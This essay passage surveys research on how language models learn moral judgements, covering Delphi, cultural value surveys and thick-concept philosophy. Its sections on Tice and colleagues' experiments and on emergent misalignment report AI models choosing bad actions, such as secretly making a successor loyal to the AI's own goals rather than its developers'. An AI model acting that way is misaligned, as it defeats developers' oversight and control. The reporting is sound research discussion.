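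The researchers also wrote 259 new situations to test how Delphi responded to changes in context. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. When a detail made people judge an act more or less harshly, Delphi's answer always moved in the same direction. Agreement fell to 74.5 percent when the size of the change also had to match. Delphi was 16.1 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3 on these situations.

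The public soon found cases that Delphi got wrong. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labelled spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts, and verdicts in favour of genocide. Within days the institute added a disclaimer, and then terms that users had to accept before asking anything.

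Jiang and colleagues tested their model, Delphi, for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of the roughly 8,000 statements, but with about 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2 percent overall. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore have been a description of places where people don't have these rights in practice. The remaining disagreement is harder to explain this way. Delphi was also unreliable about customs abroad. For example, it called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there find it offensive.

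The researchers tried two remedies. First, they collected people's judgements of questions that the public demo had got wrong. Adding these to Delphi's training data cut its errors on the human rights test by about half. Second, they built a hybrid that splits a situation into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child", and combines Delphi's verdicts on the parts with ten moral rules written by people. It then looks for the overall verdict that contradicts the fewest of these verdicts and rules. The hybrid adds moral background by hand, which the original project had mostly tried to avoid.

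*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that Delphi confuses describing people's moral views with prescribing what to do. A description of public opinion can include conflicting judgements, but Delphi has to give one answer to each question, and a user who asks whether something is wrong will probably take the answer as advice. Jiang and colleagues say they don't necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank. They were inspired by John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for principles in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later added that principles of justice should sometimes overrule those judgements, but Delphi on its own has only the judgements to work from.

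### High correlations and wrong ratings

Psychologists also became interested in using language models as stand-ins for people in experiments. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios with people's ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. The model had first received 16 other scenarios, according to Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023).

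That correlation is less impressive than it looks. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) notes that the scenarios came from earlier psychological studies and ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. Some of them may have been in GPT-3.5's training data, perhaps with discussion of how people had responded. Almost anyone would rate serious harm as worse than yelling, so a high correlation is fairly easy to get over such a wide range.

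Correlation also doesn't capture some kinds of error. If people rate five acts at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model rates them at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, although four of the five ratings are wrong. Language models seem to err in a similar way. *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (Ohio State University, 2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them on 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

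Errors of this sort can change the verdict when considerations conflict. Suppose people score breaking a trivial promise at −1 and helping an accident victim at +2, and judge doing both by the sum, +1. A model that tripled the negative scores and left the positive ones unchanged would rank single acts exactly as people do. But in Ross's case its total would be −3 + 2 = −1, which implies that the driver should keep her appointment instead of helping.

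Developers can also fine-tune a model to imitate participants. Centaur, a 2025 model, learned from about 10 million human responses from 160 psychological experiments. Its creators say it can simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* disputes this claim with counterexamples.

Delphi's results on new cases, which a model can't have memorised, were mixed. It handled changes of context well in the 259 situations that its makers wrote, but failed on many that strangers made up to draw out bad answers. The strangers' cases were selected for its worst answers, so they don't show how often it failed. These comparisons also used old models. GPT-4o, the newer of the two that Grizzard's team tested, is far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. None of these results shows how well the leading models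 would match people's judgements on cases written after their training.

### Models that read only old books

If a model learns its moral judgements from text, training it on different text should change them. Several groups have tested this, more or less directly, by training models only on writing from before a certain date.

The largest of these models, talkie, has 13 billion parameters. It learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, according to its makers' page, talkie-lm. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) gave talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, 12 unfinished sentences to complete with a verdict and a reason, on matters such as abortion, the death penalty and married women's paid work. The researchers sampled 25 answers per sentence from each model and generally treated the side it chose most often as its verdict.

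The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 questions. Talkie called spanking a misbehaving child "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", and predicted that marriages between people of different races would fail. Its answers on spanking and euthanasia were divided, as one would expect from a model that has learned a mixture of opinions. GPT-5.5 gave no verdict of its own in 94 of 300 trials, so the researchers restricted it to two options. Its answers to each question then converged on a single word. Fine-tuning may have caused both the missing verdicts and the uniform answers.

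Moral views in general depend less on the date of the text than ten out of 12 suggests, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested questions, some of them because public opinion had changed a great deal. Talkie's defence of the death penalty starts from how dreadful murder is, which a modern model would hardly dispute. The models also differ in size and in how their developers trained them. A better comparison is possible, because Talkie's makers have released a modern counterpart with the same architecture and amount of training computation.

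The questions also test talkie on cases written after its training text. Most came from Gallup polls that began in the mid-1930s, and the training text stops in 1930. The side talkie chose matched the majority in the earliest available poll on 5 of 8 questions. Random guessing would do at least that well about 36 percent of the time, so this is little evidence that talkie's answers reflect the views of people of its day. But some of the polls date from decades after 1930, when opinion could have changed, and one question, on abortion, was not closely comparable. Talkie was also trained mostly on the work of people who could get their writing published and preserved, while Gallup also interviewed people who could not.

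Smaller models show the same dependence on their sources, but the evidence is thinner. The models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) learned from 3.1 billion words of pre-1918 Polish. When the researchers gave two of them a period phrase about "the Jewish question", one produced an antisemitic stereotype and the other invented contradictory population figures. A neutral prompt about news from Warsaw led to a birth notice. Each result is a single sample, and the first prompt made prejudice more likely by naming the topic.

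It's hard to keep modern knowledge and attitudes out of a language model meant to learn only from old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, report that one such model, talkie, could name the American president of 1936. They are more worried about fine-tuning, because developers usually use conversations written by modern people or modern models, which carry modern attitudes. Their own model has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. To teach it to answer questions, they built answers from old documents, using only words from the source passage and common words such as "the". A thousand of these examples were enough for one version of the model. They didn't measure its moral views, but their precautions suggest that a small amount of fine-tuning could easily replace a model's original outlook.

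### Adding and removing stories about AI

Tice and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, from the plots of films about murderous robots to technical papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. The researchers tested whether a model trained on such text behaves like the AIs described there when told it is an AI assistant.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They trained one model on the unfiltered text. For another, they replaced documents that mentioned AI or sinister non-human minds, about 9 percent of the web text. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total. Other language models generated these documents, in forms such as news stories, research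 papers and film plots, about AIs facing serious choices. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The artificial documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers kept the remaining 1,503 out of them. Before any fine-tuning, the models chose the bad action this often:

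| Text in training | Scenarios in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the model trained on ordinary text barely preferred good conduct. The stories of bad AIs only brought it to the level of guessing. The stories of good AIs had a much larger effect, which extended to scenarios the stories didn't cover. The model that had read almost nothing about AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. It may have relied instead on what its text contained about how people ought to behave.

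The effect of the good stories survived fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the fine-tuned model trained on them chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The timing of the stories made little difference. Without that instruction, a model trained on 500 million tokens of them in the last 1 percent of its training chose badly 15.2 percent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2 percent for a model trained on about ten times as many throughout. Training on the stories lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

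Surprisingly, the model trained on stories of bad AIs behaved better than the ordinary model after the same fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear concept of bad conduct is easier to train away from it.

The researchers could afford only one training run for most versions, so they can't say how much the figures would vary by chance. In each question, the model picks between two short descriptions, which doesn't show whether it would act on its choice. The questions are also about how an AI should behave towards its developers, a small part of morality in which people have had little practice.

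### Does fine-tuning select values or instil them?

In 2025 researchers reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad conduct can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. This may be because fine-tuning selects among values that the model learned to imitate in pretraining, or because it teaches the model new ones.

A simple model shows how selection could spread bad conduct so widely. Suppose pretraining has taught a network to imitate two kinds of adviser. Nine in ten are kind and give harmful advice 2 percent of the time. One in ten is callous and does so 80 percent of the time. Overall, the network gives harmful advice about 10 percent of the time:

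0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.098

Developers then fine-tune it on careless answers about car repair, each of which is three times as likely to come from the callous adviser. The odds of callous to kind start at 1 to 9. Four examples multiply them by 3⁴, or 81, which makes them 9 to 1. The network will now give harmful advice about 72 percent of the time:

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.722

This applies to marriage and medicine too, although every example was about cars. Real training adjusts weights rather than calculating odds, so it would need more than four examples, but it could have a similar effect. If fine-tuning instead taught each verdict separately, training on careless answers about cars should mostly affect the model's answers about cars.

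*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for selection. Before the narrow fine-tuning, the researchers recorded models' internal activity in response to test questions, and they could use it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards, so the damage must have depended partly on what the models had already learned. Fine-tuning also changed the activity in fairly similar ways for the narrow training examples and the unrelated test questions, as one would expect if a single shift, like the one from kind to callous, affected both. The researchers tried different training schedules but found no good way for the models to learn the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere.

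Zhang and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of the selection story, in which narrow fine-tuning just strips away earlier safety training and exposes the pretrained model underneath. The misaligned models' scores usually differed significantly from the pretrained model's in both average and spread, although there were some signs that the two sets of scores rose and fell together across questions. Misalignment also affected some kinds of question much more than others, whereas a single change of character might have affected them all.

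The Delphi experiments look more like selecting moral knowledge the model already had than instilling new knowledge, since the examples in GPT-3's prompt added more than 20 percentage points without changing its weights. The slower rise from 86.9 to 93.2 percent took over a million further judgements and seems more like new learning. The extra training on the demo's mistakes probably also taught Delphi something new, since it filled gaps in the Norm Bank.

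Tice and colleagues also found that stories of good AIs didn't protect a model against emergent misalignment. On the selection reading, this isn't surprising, because a model trained on millions of stories about good AIs has also been trained on text about bad ones and about cruel people, so narrow fine-tuning can still select something bad. Tice and colleagues cite other research in which models resisted further training and drifted back towards tendencies acquired in pretraining.

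A few thousand examples probably select among moral judgements a large pretrained model has already learned, more than they teach it new ones. This distinction becomes less clear as the number of examples grows. Selection also depends on earlier learning, and a model with very little pretraining shows what happens when there is little to select from.

### Ten million words

In *Mini Minds*, Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023) trained two small models on 10 million words, mostly from film subtitles, children's books, simple encyclopaedia articles and conversation. They then tested the models on ETHICS, a set of short moral questions grouped by theme, including justice, duty and the pleasantness of outcomes.

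One model, with 66 million parameters, received 15 examples in its prompt, much as GPT-3 did with the Norm Bank. Its accuracy was between 49.6 and 53.3 percent on four of the five themes, about what guessing would give. On the fifth theme, virtue, its accuracy was 72 percent. That task is close to a vocabulary test, because it asks whether a word such as "caring" fits a sentence about somebody who never harms his friends.

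The other model, with 16 million parameters, was fine-tuned on each theme and scored between 64.6 and 74.1 percent on the four themes it could attempt. So examples in a prompt elicited very little from a model trained on 10 million words, but fine-tuning did teach such a model something. It may have learned something quite shallow, since a model can often do better than chance by learning which words tend to appear in descriptions of bad behaviour.

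We can't tell from these scores how much text a model needs to learn moral judgement. The two models were thousands of times smaller than GPT-3 as well as trained on less text, and they also struggled with ordinary language. A model that can't understand a sentence about a broken promise will fail the question regardless of what it has learned about morality.

### A child's words and a model's

Children become competent moral judges on far fewer words than a large model reads. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) assumes a rough upper limit of 1 million words a month for an American child who hears English. At that rate, a child would hear 36 million words by her third birthday. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. That limit is based on an estimate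 of all the speech around a child, including speech she overhears. At 1 million words a month, a child would take a little over eight years to hear 100 million words.

If a token is about three quarters of a word, the training texts compare with a childhood roughly as follows:

| Training text | Words | Years of listening |
|---|---|---|
| *Mini Minds* | 10 million | 0.8 |
| BabyLM limit | 100 million | 8 |
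| *Wieszcz-XIX* | 3.1 billion | 260 |
| The 1913 model | 40 billion | 3,400 |
| Talkie | 195 billion | 16,000 |
| Tice and colleagues' models | 410 billion | 34,000 |

Leading language models are trained on trillions of words, far more than a child hears. This comparison doesn't show how much data either children or models need to learn morality, so it doesn't by itself support a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for an innate moral endowment.

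Most of the text a language model learns from has nothing to do with right and wrong. The model has to learn grammar, geography and what a café is from the same text, and nobody knows how much text it would need if it already knew these things. The amount needed for morality alone could be small. Fewer than 2,000 judgements brought Delphi to 86.9 percent, and a child who hears 20 remarks a day about what is naughty, kind or unfair hears that many in about three months. At that rate, the full Norm Bank would take more than 230 years. But Delphi had already been trained on general text, some of which was about morality.

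The child also learns from faces, slaps and hugs. The BabyLM texts leave these out, and they aren't a full record of what children hear. The organisers had fewer than 10 million transcribed words of speech addressed to children, so they filled the rest of the dataset with other material, including books and subtitles. A model that fails after training on these texts could be missing an innate drive, sight and touch, or the remarks that nobody transcribed.

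The total amount of text the model was trained on may also be more than the minimum it needs to learn moral judgement. Developers train on as much text as they can to make a model more useful in general, and they don't stop when its moral verdicts become acceptable. To find the minimum, somebody would have to train otherwise identical models on increasing amounts of text, with moral talk removed for some of the models, and test each one on new cases. The closest experiment so far is by Tice and colleagues, who removed text about AI but kept nearly all the text about how people should treat each other.

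## Whose moral views a language model reproduces

People in different countries disagree about whether divorce is justifiable, so a model that gives everybody the same answer will match some populations better than others. Researchers find out which populations a model matches best by asking models and people the same questions.

### How to measure the distance

Interviewers for the World Values Survey ask large samples of adults in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and morals. Suppose researchers put two of its questions to a model, both with answers from 1 to 10: how justifiable divorce is, and how important God is in the respondent's life. They then compare the model's answers with the averages of three invented countries:

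| | Divorce is justifiable | God is important | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 4 | |
| Country A | 8 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Country B | 5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Country C | 3 | 9 | 7.8 |

Each row is a point on a graph with one axis for each question, and the distance is the length of the straight line between two points:

distance = √((difference on divorce)² + (difference on God)²)

For country C, that is √(6² + 5²) = √61, or about 7.8. The model's answers are most like those of country A.

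Real studies use more questions and often combine the answers into a few scales. The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, for example, combines answers to ten questions into two. The first runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality. The second runs from traditional to secular values.

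Comparing averages can mislead. If half the people in a country answered 1 on a question about divorce and the other half answered 9, a model that always answered 5 would match the average even though nobody gave that answer. Some researchers therefore compare the whole spread of answers.

### From early GPT models to Chinese ones

Early studies found that models answered most like people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) sampled 1,000 answers to each survey question from one of OpenAI's GPT models and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, while Ethiopia and Pakistan were among the nations whose answers differed most from the model's. The more a nation differed culturally from the United States,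 the less the model's answers resembled its people's (a correlation of −0.70). In some respects, though, the model was unlike any human population.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five GPT models on the cultural map with 107 countries and territories. They told each model to answer as an average human being, using ten wordings of the prompt for all but the oldest model. GPT-4o's answers placed it 0.20 units from Finland, whose values are not typical of people worldwide, and 4.10 from Jordan.

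All these models came from one American company, so their answers might have reflected its staff or raters. Chinese models offer a test of this. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave ten Chinese and ten American models a moral foundations questionnaire and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. On both, the Chinese models also answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, although the Chinese government requires them to embed socialist values. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models.

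On the moral foundations questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Some of the models' similarity to Americans may therefore come from a peculiarity of the American answers, such as less variation among them. But the models' answers were closer to Americans' by a much larger margin than the Chinese average was, and the World Values Survey answers didn't have this problem.

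Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, got a similar result with a different survey, by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of China, even when the researchers wrote in Chinese and told them to answer as Chinese people. But in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), the Chinese model Qwen matched China closely on all of Hofstede's dimensions, while DeepSeek didn't. The developers' nationality seems to matter less than one might expect, which makes shared training text a more likely source of the common lean.

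### Trolleys in 107 languages

Survey questions are abstract, and a model might give Western answers to them but judge particular cases differently. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote 460 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes that must hit one of two groups. They translated the dilemmas into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models. For each model, they recorded how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, and high-status people over low-status people. They compared these six rates with about 40 million human answers from the Moral Machine website.

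The distance between a model and people could range from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3, came within 0.6. GPT-4o Mini did worst, mainly because it tended to choose the same side every time. This measure penalizes consistency heavily. If people preferred one side 75 percent of the time on all six dimensions, a model that always chose that side would be √(6 × 0.25²), or about 0.61, away from them, even though it agreed with the majority in every case. A bad score may therefore mean that a model no longer reproduces the disagreement among people, which fine-tuning can cause, rather than that its priorities differ from theirs.

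English had no special advantage in this study. The best-matching model, Llama 3.1 70B, was closer to people in Chinese (0.38) and Hindi (0.51) than in English (0.58). For most models, a language's number of speakers made no significant difference to how closely the model matched people.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with newer models and a different task. It tested 13 models on dilemmas that native speakers of six languages had judged. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. These models had to reason step by step in each language, whereas Jin's only had to complete a short sentence, so part of the difference in scores may come from how well the models handle each language. A model that misreads a Hindi dilemma gets the same low score as one that understands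 it but disagrees with the Hindi speakers.

Farid and colleagues also examined the reasons that Qwen3.5-27B, one of the better models, gave for its verdicts. Its reasons were mostly about outcomes in five of the six languages, and more about duty in Hindi. Another language model classified the reasons, though its classifications agreed fairly well with a human expert's on a small sample. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) similarly found that one model's moral evaluations varied with the language but didn't preserve the differences between nations, so a model's views can change with the language without matching those of the people who speak it.

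### Does the profile belong to the model or to the questionnaire?

Suppose the researchers in the invented example list the answers from 10 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 10, and the model's answer on divorce drops from 9 to 6. That answer is now 2.2 points from both country A and country B, so it is no longer closer to country A than to country B, although the model itself hasn't changed.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that this happens in practice. They gave 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or with words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each question had four options, so one step is 0.33. A model that moved one step in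 the same direction on a third of the questions would shift by about as much as countries typically differ.

They also re-examined a report that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o did rank countries when they forced it to choose between them, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time, for all pairs of 11 countries. The ranking may still reveal something about how GPT-4o would break a tie, but it is poor evidence that the model would treat people unequally when it isn't forced to choose.

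A model can match a population's average survey answers without matching how those answers are related. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, points out that people who want a larger role for religion, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. One small model's average answers were about as close to Americans' as those of some other Western countries are. But the links between its answers differed from the human pattern far more than any two of the human populations differed from each other. When the same model always gave its most probable reply, instead of a sampled one, even the averages stopped matching.

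The best reply to the objection is that the Western lean persists despite this noise. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested 12 models, several of them Chinese, with 30 versions of the instructions. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. With neutral instructions, the other ten all landed on the self-expression side. If each model's position were just noise around the middle of the map, all ten would land on that side about once in a thousand tries.

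Nguyen and Ahmad are nevertheless sceptical about exact positions. A friendlier or more combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units, as far as some countries are from each other. They also compared the noise in each model's answers with the spread between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that the researchers could assess. A high ratio means that researchers can't reliably distinguish one model from another on that question. This is weaker evidence against a Western lean than it may seem, because if every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the variation between models would be tiny and the ratio would be high, however far their answers were from Jordan's.

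The models' lean towards self-expression and secular values could still be partly an artefact of the questions and their format, which were the same for every model. Friendly and combative instructions both tended to push models further in that direction, so the neutral instructions may do so too. There is good evidence that the models broadly resemble Western populations, but not that a particular model is more Finnish than Dutch.

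### Naming a country

The easiest way to change a model's profile is to tell it to answer as a person born and living in a certain country, which takes one sentence and no training data. Tao and colleagues found that this instruction cut GPT-4o's average distance from the countries on the map from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and the match did not improve for 29 percent of countries and territories. Naming any country may shift the model's answers, even when its default answers were already close to that country's.

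The wording of the request matters a great deal. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions to four more recent models in seven languages, for 13 combinations of language and country. The figures measure how much closer each model's answers were to local people's answers than its default English answers were. A negative figure means the model's answers moved further from local people's.

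| What the prompt contained | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question in the local language | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| An instruction to answer as if from there | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| A request to predict a local person's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

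Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction reduced the distance from 0.343 to 0.270. The improvement is larger than it seems because no single answer can match a divided population.

The models did best on religion and badly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overstated how much Indians trust their institutions and did not predict the high trust that Chinese people report. The predictions also brought little improvement for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the models needed to make small, selective changes.

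### Changing the language or the training

Changing only the language gives less consistent results. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) reports that GPT's answers put more weight on relationships and context in Chinese than in English. *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) disputes this. In Luther and Brown's study, switching from English to Chinese brought six models 15 percent closer to China in total, while asking in English but telling them to answer as Chinese people brought them 30 percent closer. Haslett and colleagues found only slight shifts from either method.

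Examples of local answers help somewhat. When Khan and colleagues only told models to answer as people from a given country, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from those people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. The ratio fell to 1.94 when a program built the prompt from human answers to half of the 180 questions. Even then, people from another country were a better guide than the model. This looks much worse than Tao's result for Jordan, perhaps because Khan's team compared the answers one by one. Errors on different questions can cancel out on a map with only two scales, like Tao's.

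Fine-tuning on local data should be more thorough, but the evidence is mixed. Tao and colleagues cite studies in which it improved the match with local values, while Luther and Brown say attempts in Sweden and Japan had limited results. Libovický cites research in which training on answers to the World Values Survey made a model's picture of different cultures more uniform and damaged its factual knowledge. The survey has fewer than 300 questions, so a model can learn from it how people in a country view divorce in general, but almost nothing about how they judge a particular divorce. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three smaller models built for Arabic, Russian or Hindi. None predicted local answers as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini, though the difference in size makes this a weak test of local training.

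Naming a country can also produce stereotypes. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, had models write short stories in several languages, with and without a sentence saying where the user lives. That sentence made the stories more alike and more stereotypical. The researchers then measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between prompts with and without cultural context, and added that difference while the model was writing. This made the stories local without reducing their variety, and they were less stereotypical than those written with the extra sentence.

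Models can evidently exaggerate national differences in stories and understate them in survey answers. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' portrayals of different countries clustered near the middle of most survey scales, while the real countries were much further apart.

### Missing background or unused background

Tao's prompt named Jordan but didn't describe what Jordanians value, so the knowledge that brought GPT-4o within 0.36 of them must already have been in its weights. Veselovsky and colleagues give a simpler example of unused knowledge. Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green, but GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and green only when the question mentioned Japan. Across several models and languages, accuracy on questions about local names, cities and customs was usually more than 10 percentage points higher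 when the prompt named the country. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish, closed much of the gap.

Those questions were about facts, and moral views may be harder to retrieve. Still, Wedgwood's results suggest something similar for values, since three of the four models predicted a population's answers better than they adopted them. This needn't be a fault. A Finnish doctor who has worked in Amman for years may know exactly what her neighbours think of divorce, yet disagree with them and give her own opinion when a Jordanian asks for it. A model's default answers are therefore poor evidence of what it knows about other people's morals. It is for the model's developers and users to decide whether it should adopt the views of whoever is asking.

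In other cases the models seem to lack the background, or at least to be unable to access it. The errors about trust in India and China remained when the researchers asked directly for a prediction. The low scores in Hindi and Arabic are harder to interpret. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which covers about 80 models, finds that local languages generally give better access to local cultural knowledge, but that the models' weaker command of those languages hides this advantage. Better language training might therefore improve the answers without any new material about local morals.

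Matching a country's average also does little to reproduce the views of individuals there, since most of the variation in moral views is within societies. Nguyen and Ahmad cite earlier findings that models' opinions lean towards those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people, so even Americans may not recognise a model's "American" answers as their own. All these comparisons are also limited to populations that have been surveyed. Models' training text probably contains little by or about the Au of Papua New Guinea beyond what a few anthropologists wrote. A model would probably need an explanation of their gift customs to predict that they would refuse a generous offer.

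## Whether judging as people do requires caring as people do

A language model can predict what Jordanians think of divorce without agreeing with them. But Jordanians, Finns and everyone else whose views it predicts dislike pain, love some people more than others and resent cheats. A machine may not share these concerns, and some philosophers think that anyone who lacks them could not apply moral words correctly to unfamiliar cases.

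### Whether kindness has a shape

Words such as "cruel" and "kind" both describe and evaluate an act. Philosophers call the ideas behind them thick concepts. On one view, non-cognitivism, a thick concept combines a description that an act either fits or doesn't with a separable attitude for or against such acts. Someone without the attitude could then learn the description and pick out cruel acts as reliably as anyone, much as a vegetarian working for a butcher could learn which cuts customers will call tender.

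The philosopher John McDowell rejected this view in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that McDowell's argument relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add two, gets as far as 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, convinced that he is doing the same thing as before. The earlier numbers don't rule out his continuation. Teaching works because most pupils find the same next step natural.

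Kindness may depend even more on what people find natural. It can be kind to tell a friend that her novel doesn't work, and kind to tell a dying man that his neglected garden looks lovely. It can be kind to leave a grieving neighbour alone on Monday and unkind to do so on Friday. Described only as sounds, movements and their effects, these kind acts may share nothing that separates them from unkind ones. Only someone who sees why a person would want honesty, comfort or company at that moment can see what they have in common. The concept would then be "shapeless" to an outsider, who could memorise any number of cases without knowing how to judge the next one.

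The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith take the other side. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* opens with a case close to Ross's. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong, then change our minds when we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our original verdict. Each time, a new piece of plain description changes our judgment. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that people learn moral words from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases, so the examples must contain a pattern that a learner can pick up.

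A learner without human concerns could learn to identify kind acts only if they shared a fairly compact descriptive pattern. Two acts alike in every descriptive detail can't differ in kindness, so a complete list of possible acts would trivially separate the kind ones from the rest, but nobody could learn the list. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu considers shapelessness, the view that there is no such pattern, and finds no compelling argument against it from those who think there is one. A defender of McDowell can also explain how children learn from few examples. A child who hates being left out already groups cases much as her mother does, so a few examples are enough to show her which of her own reactions the word "unkind" goes with.

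The two sides predict different things about a machine that learns from examples. If moral concepts are shapeless and the machine has no human reactions, it should do well on the cases it has seen and badly on new ones. If the concepts follow a descriptive pattern, enough examples should let the same machine judge new cases too.

If cases differ in 40 yes-or-no respects, such as whether somebody made a promise, whether anybody bled and whether it was a Tuesday, there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible cases. The 1.7 million judgements in Delphi's data would cover at most about one in 650,000 of them. If people's judgements followed no pattern that a learner could find, Delphi could only have guessed about unfamiliar situations. Delphi agreed with people on more than nine in ten of these, so at least for everyday situations, there is a pattern that a machine can find.

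This doesn't completely refute McDowell, because Delphi's underlying model had learned from a great deal of text in which people call things cruel and explain why, so Delphi was hardly an outsider. The pattern it found may depend on people's reactions. A chemist with no sense of smell could predict which perfumes people will like by studying noses, and a program might likewise predict that people will call an act cruel by working out how they would feel about it. Such a program would disprove the claim that only someone with human concerns can apply the concept of cruelty to new cases, but not the claim that nobody can say what cruel acts have in common without mentioning human reactions.

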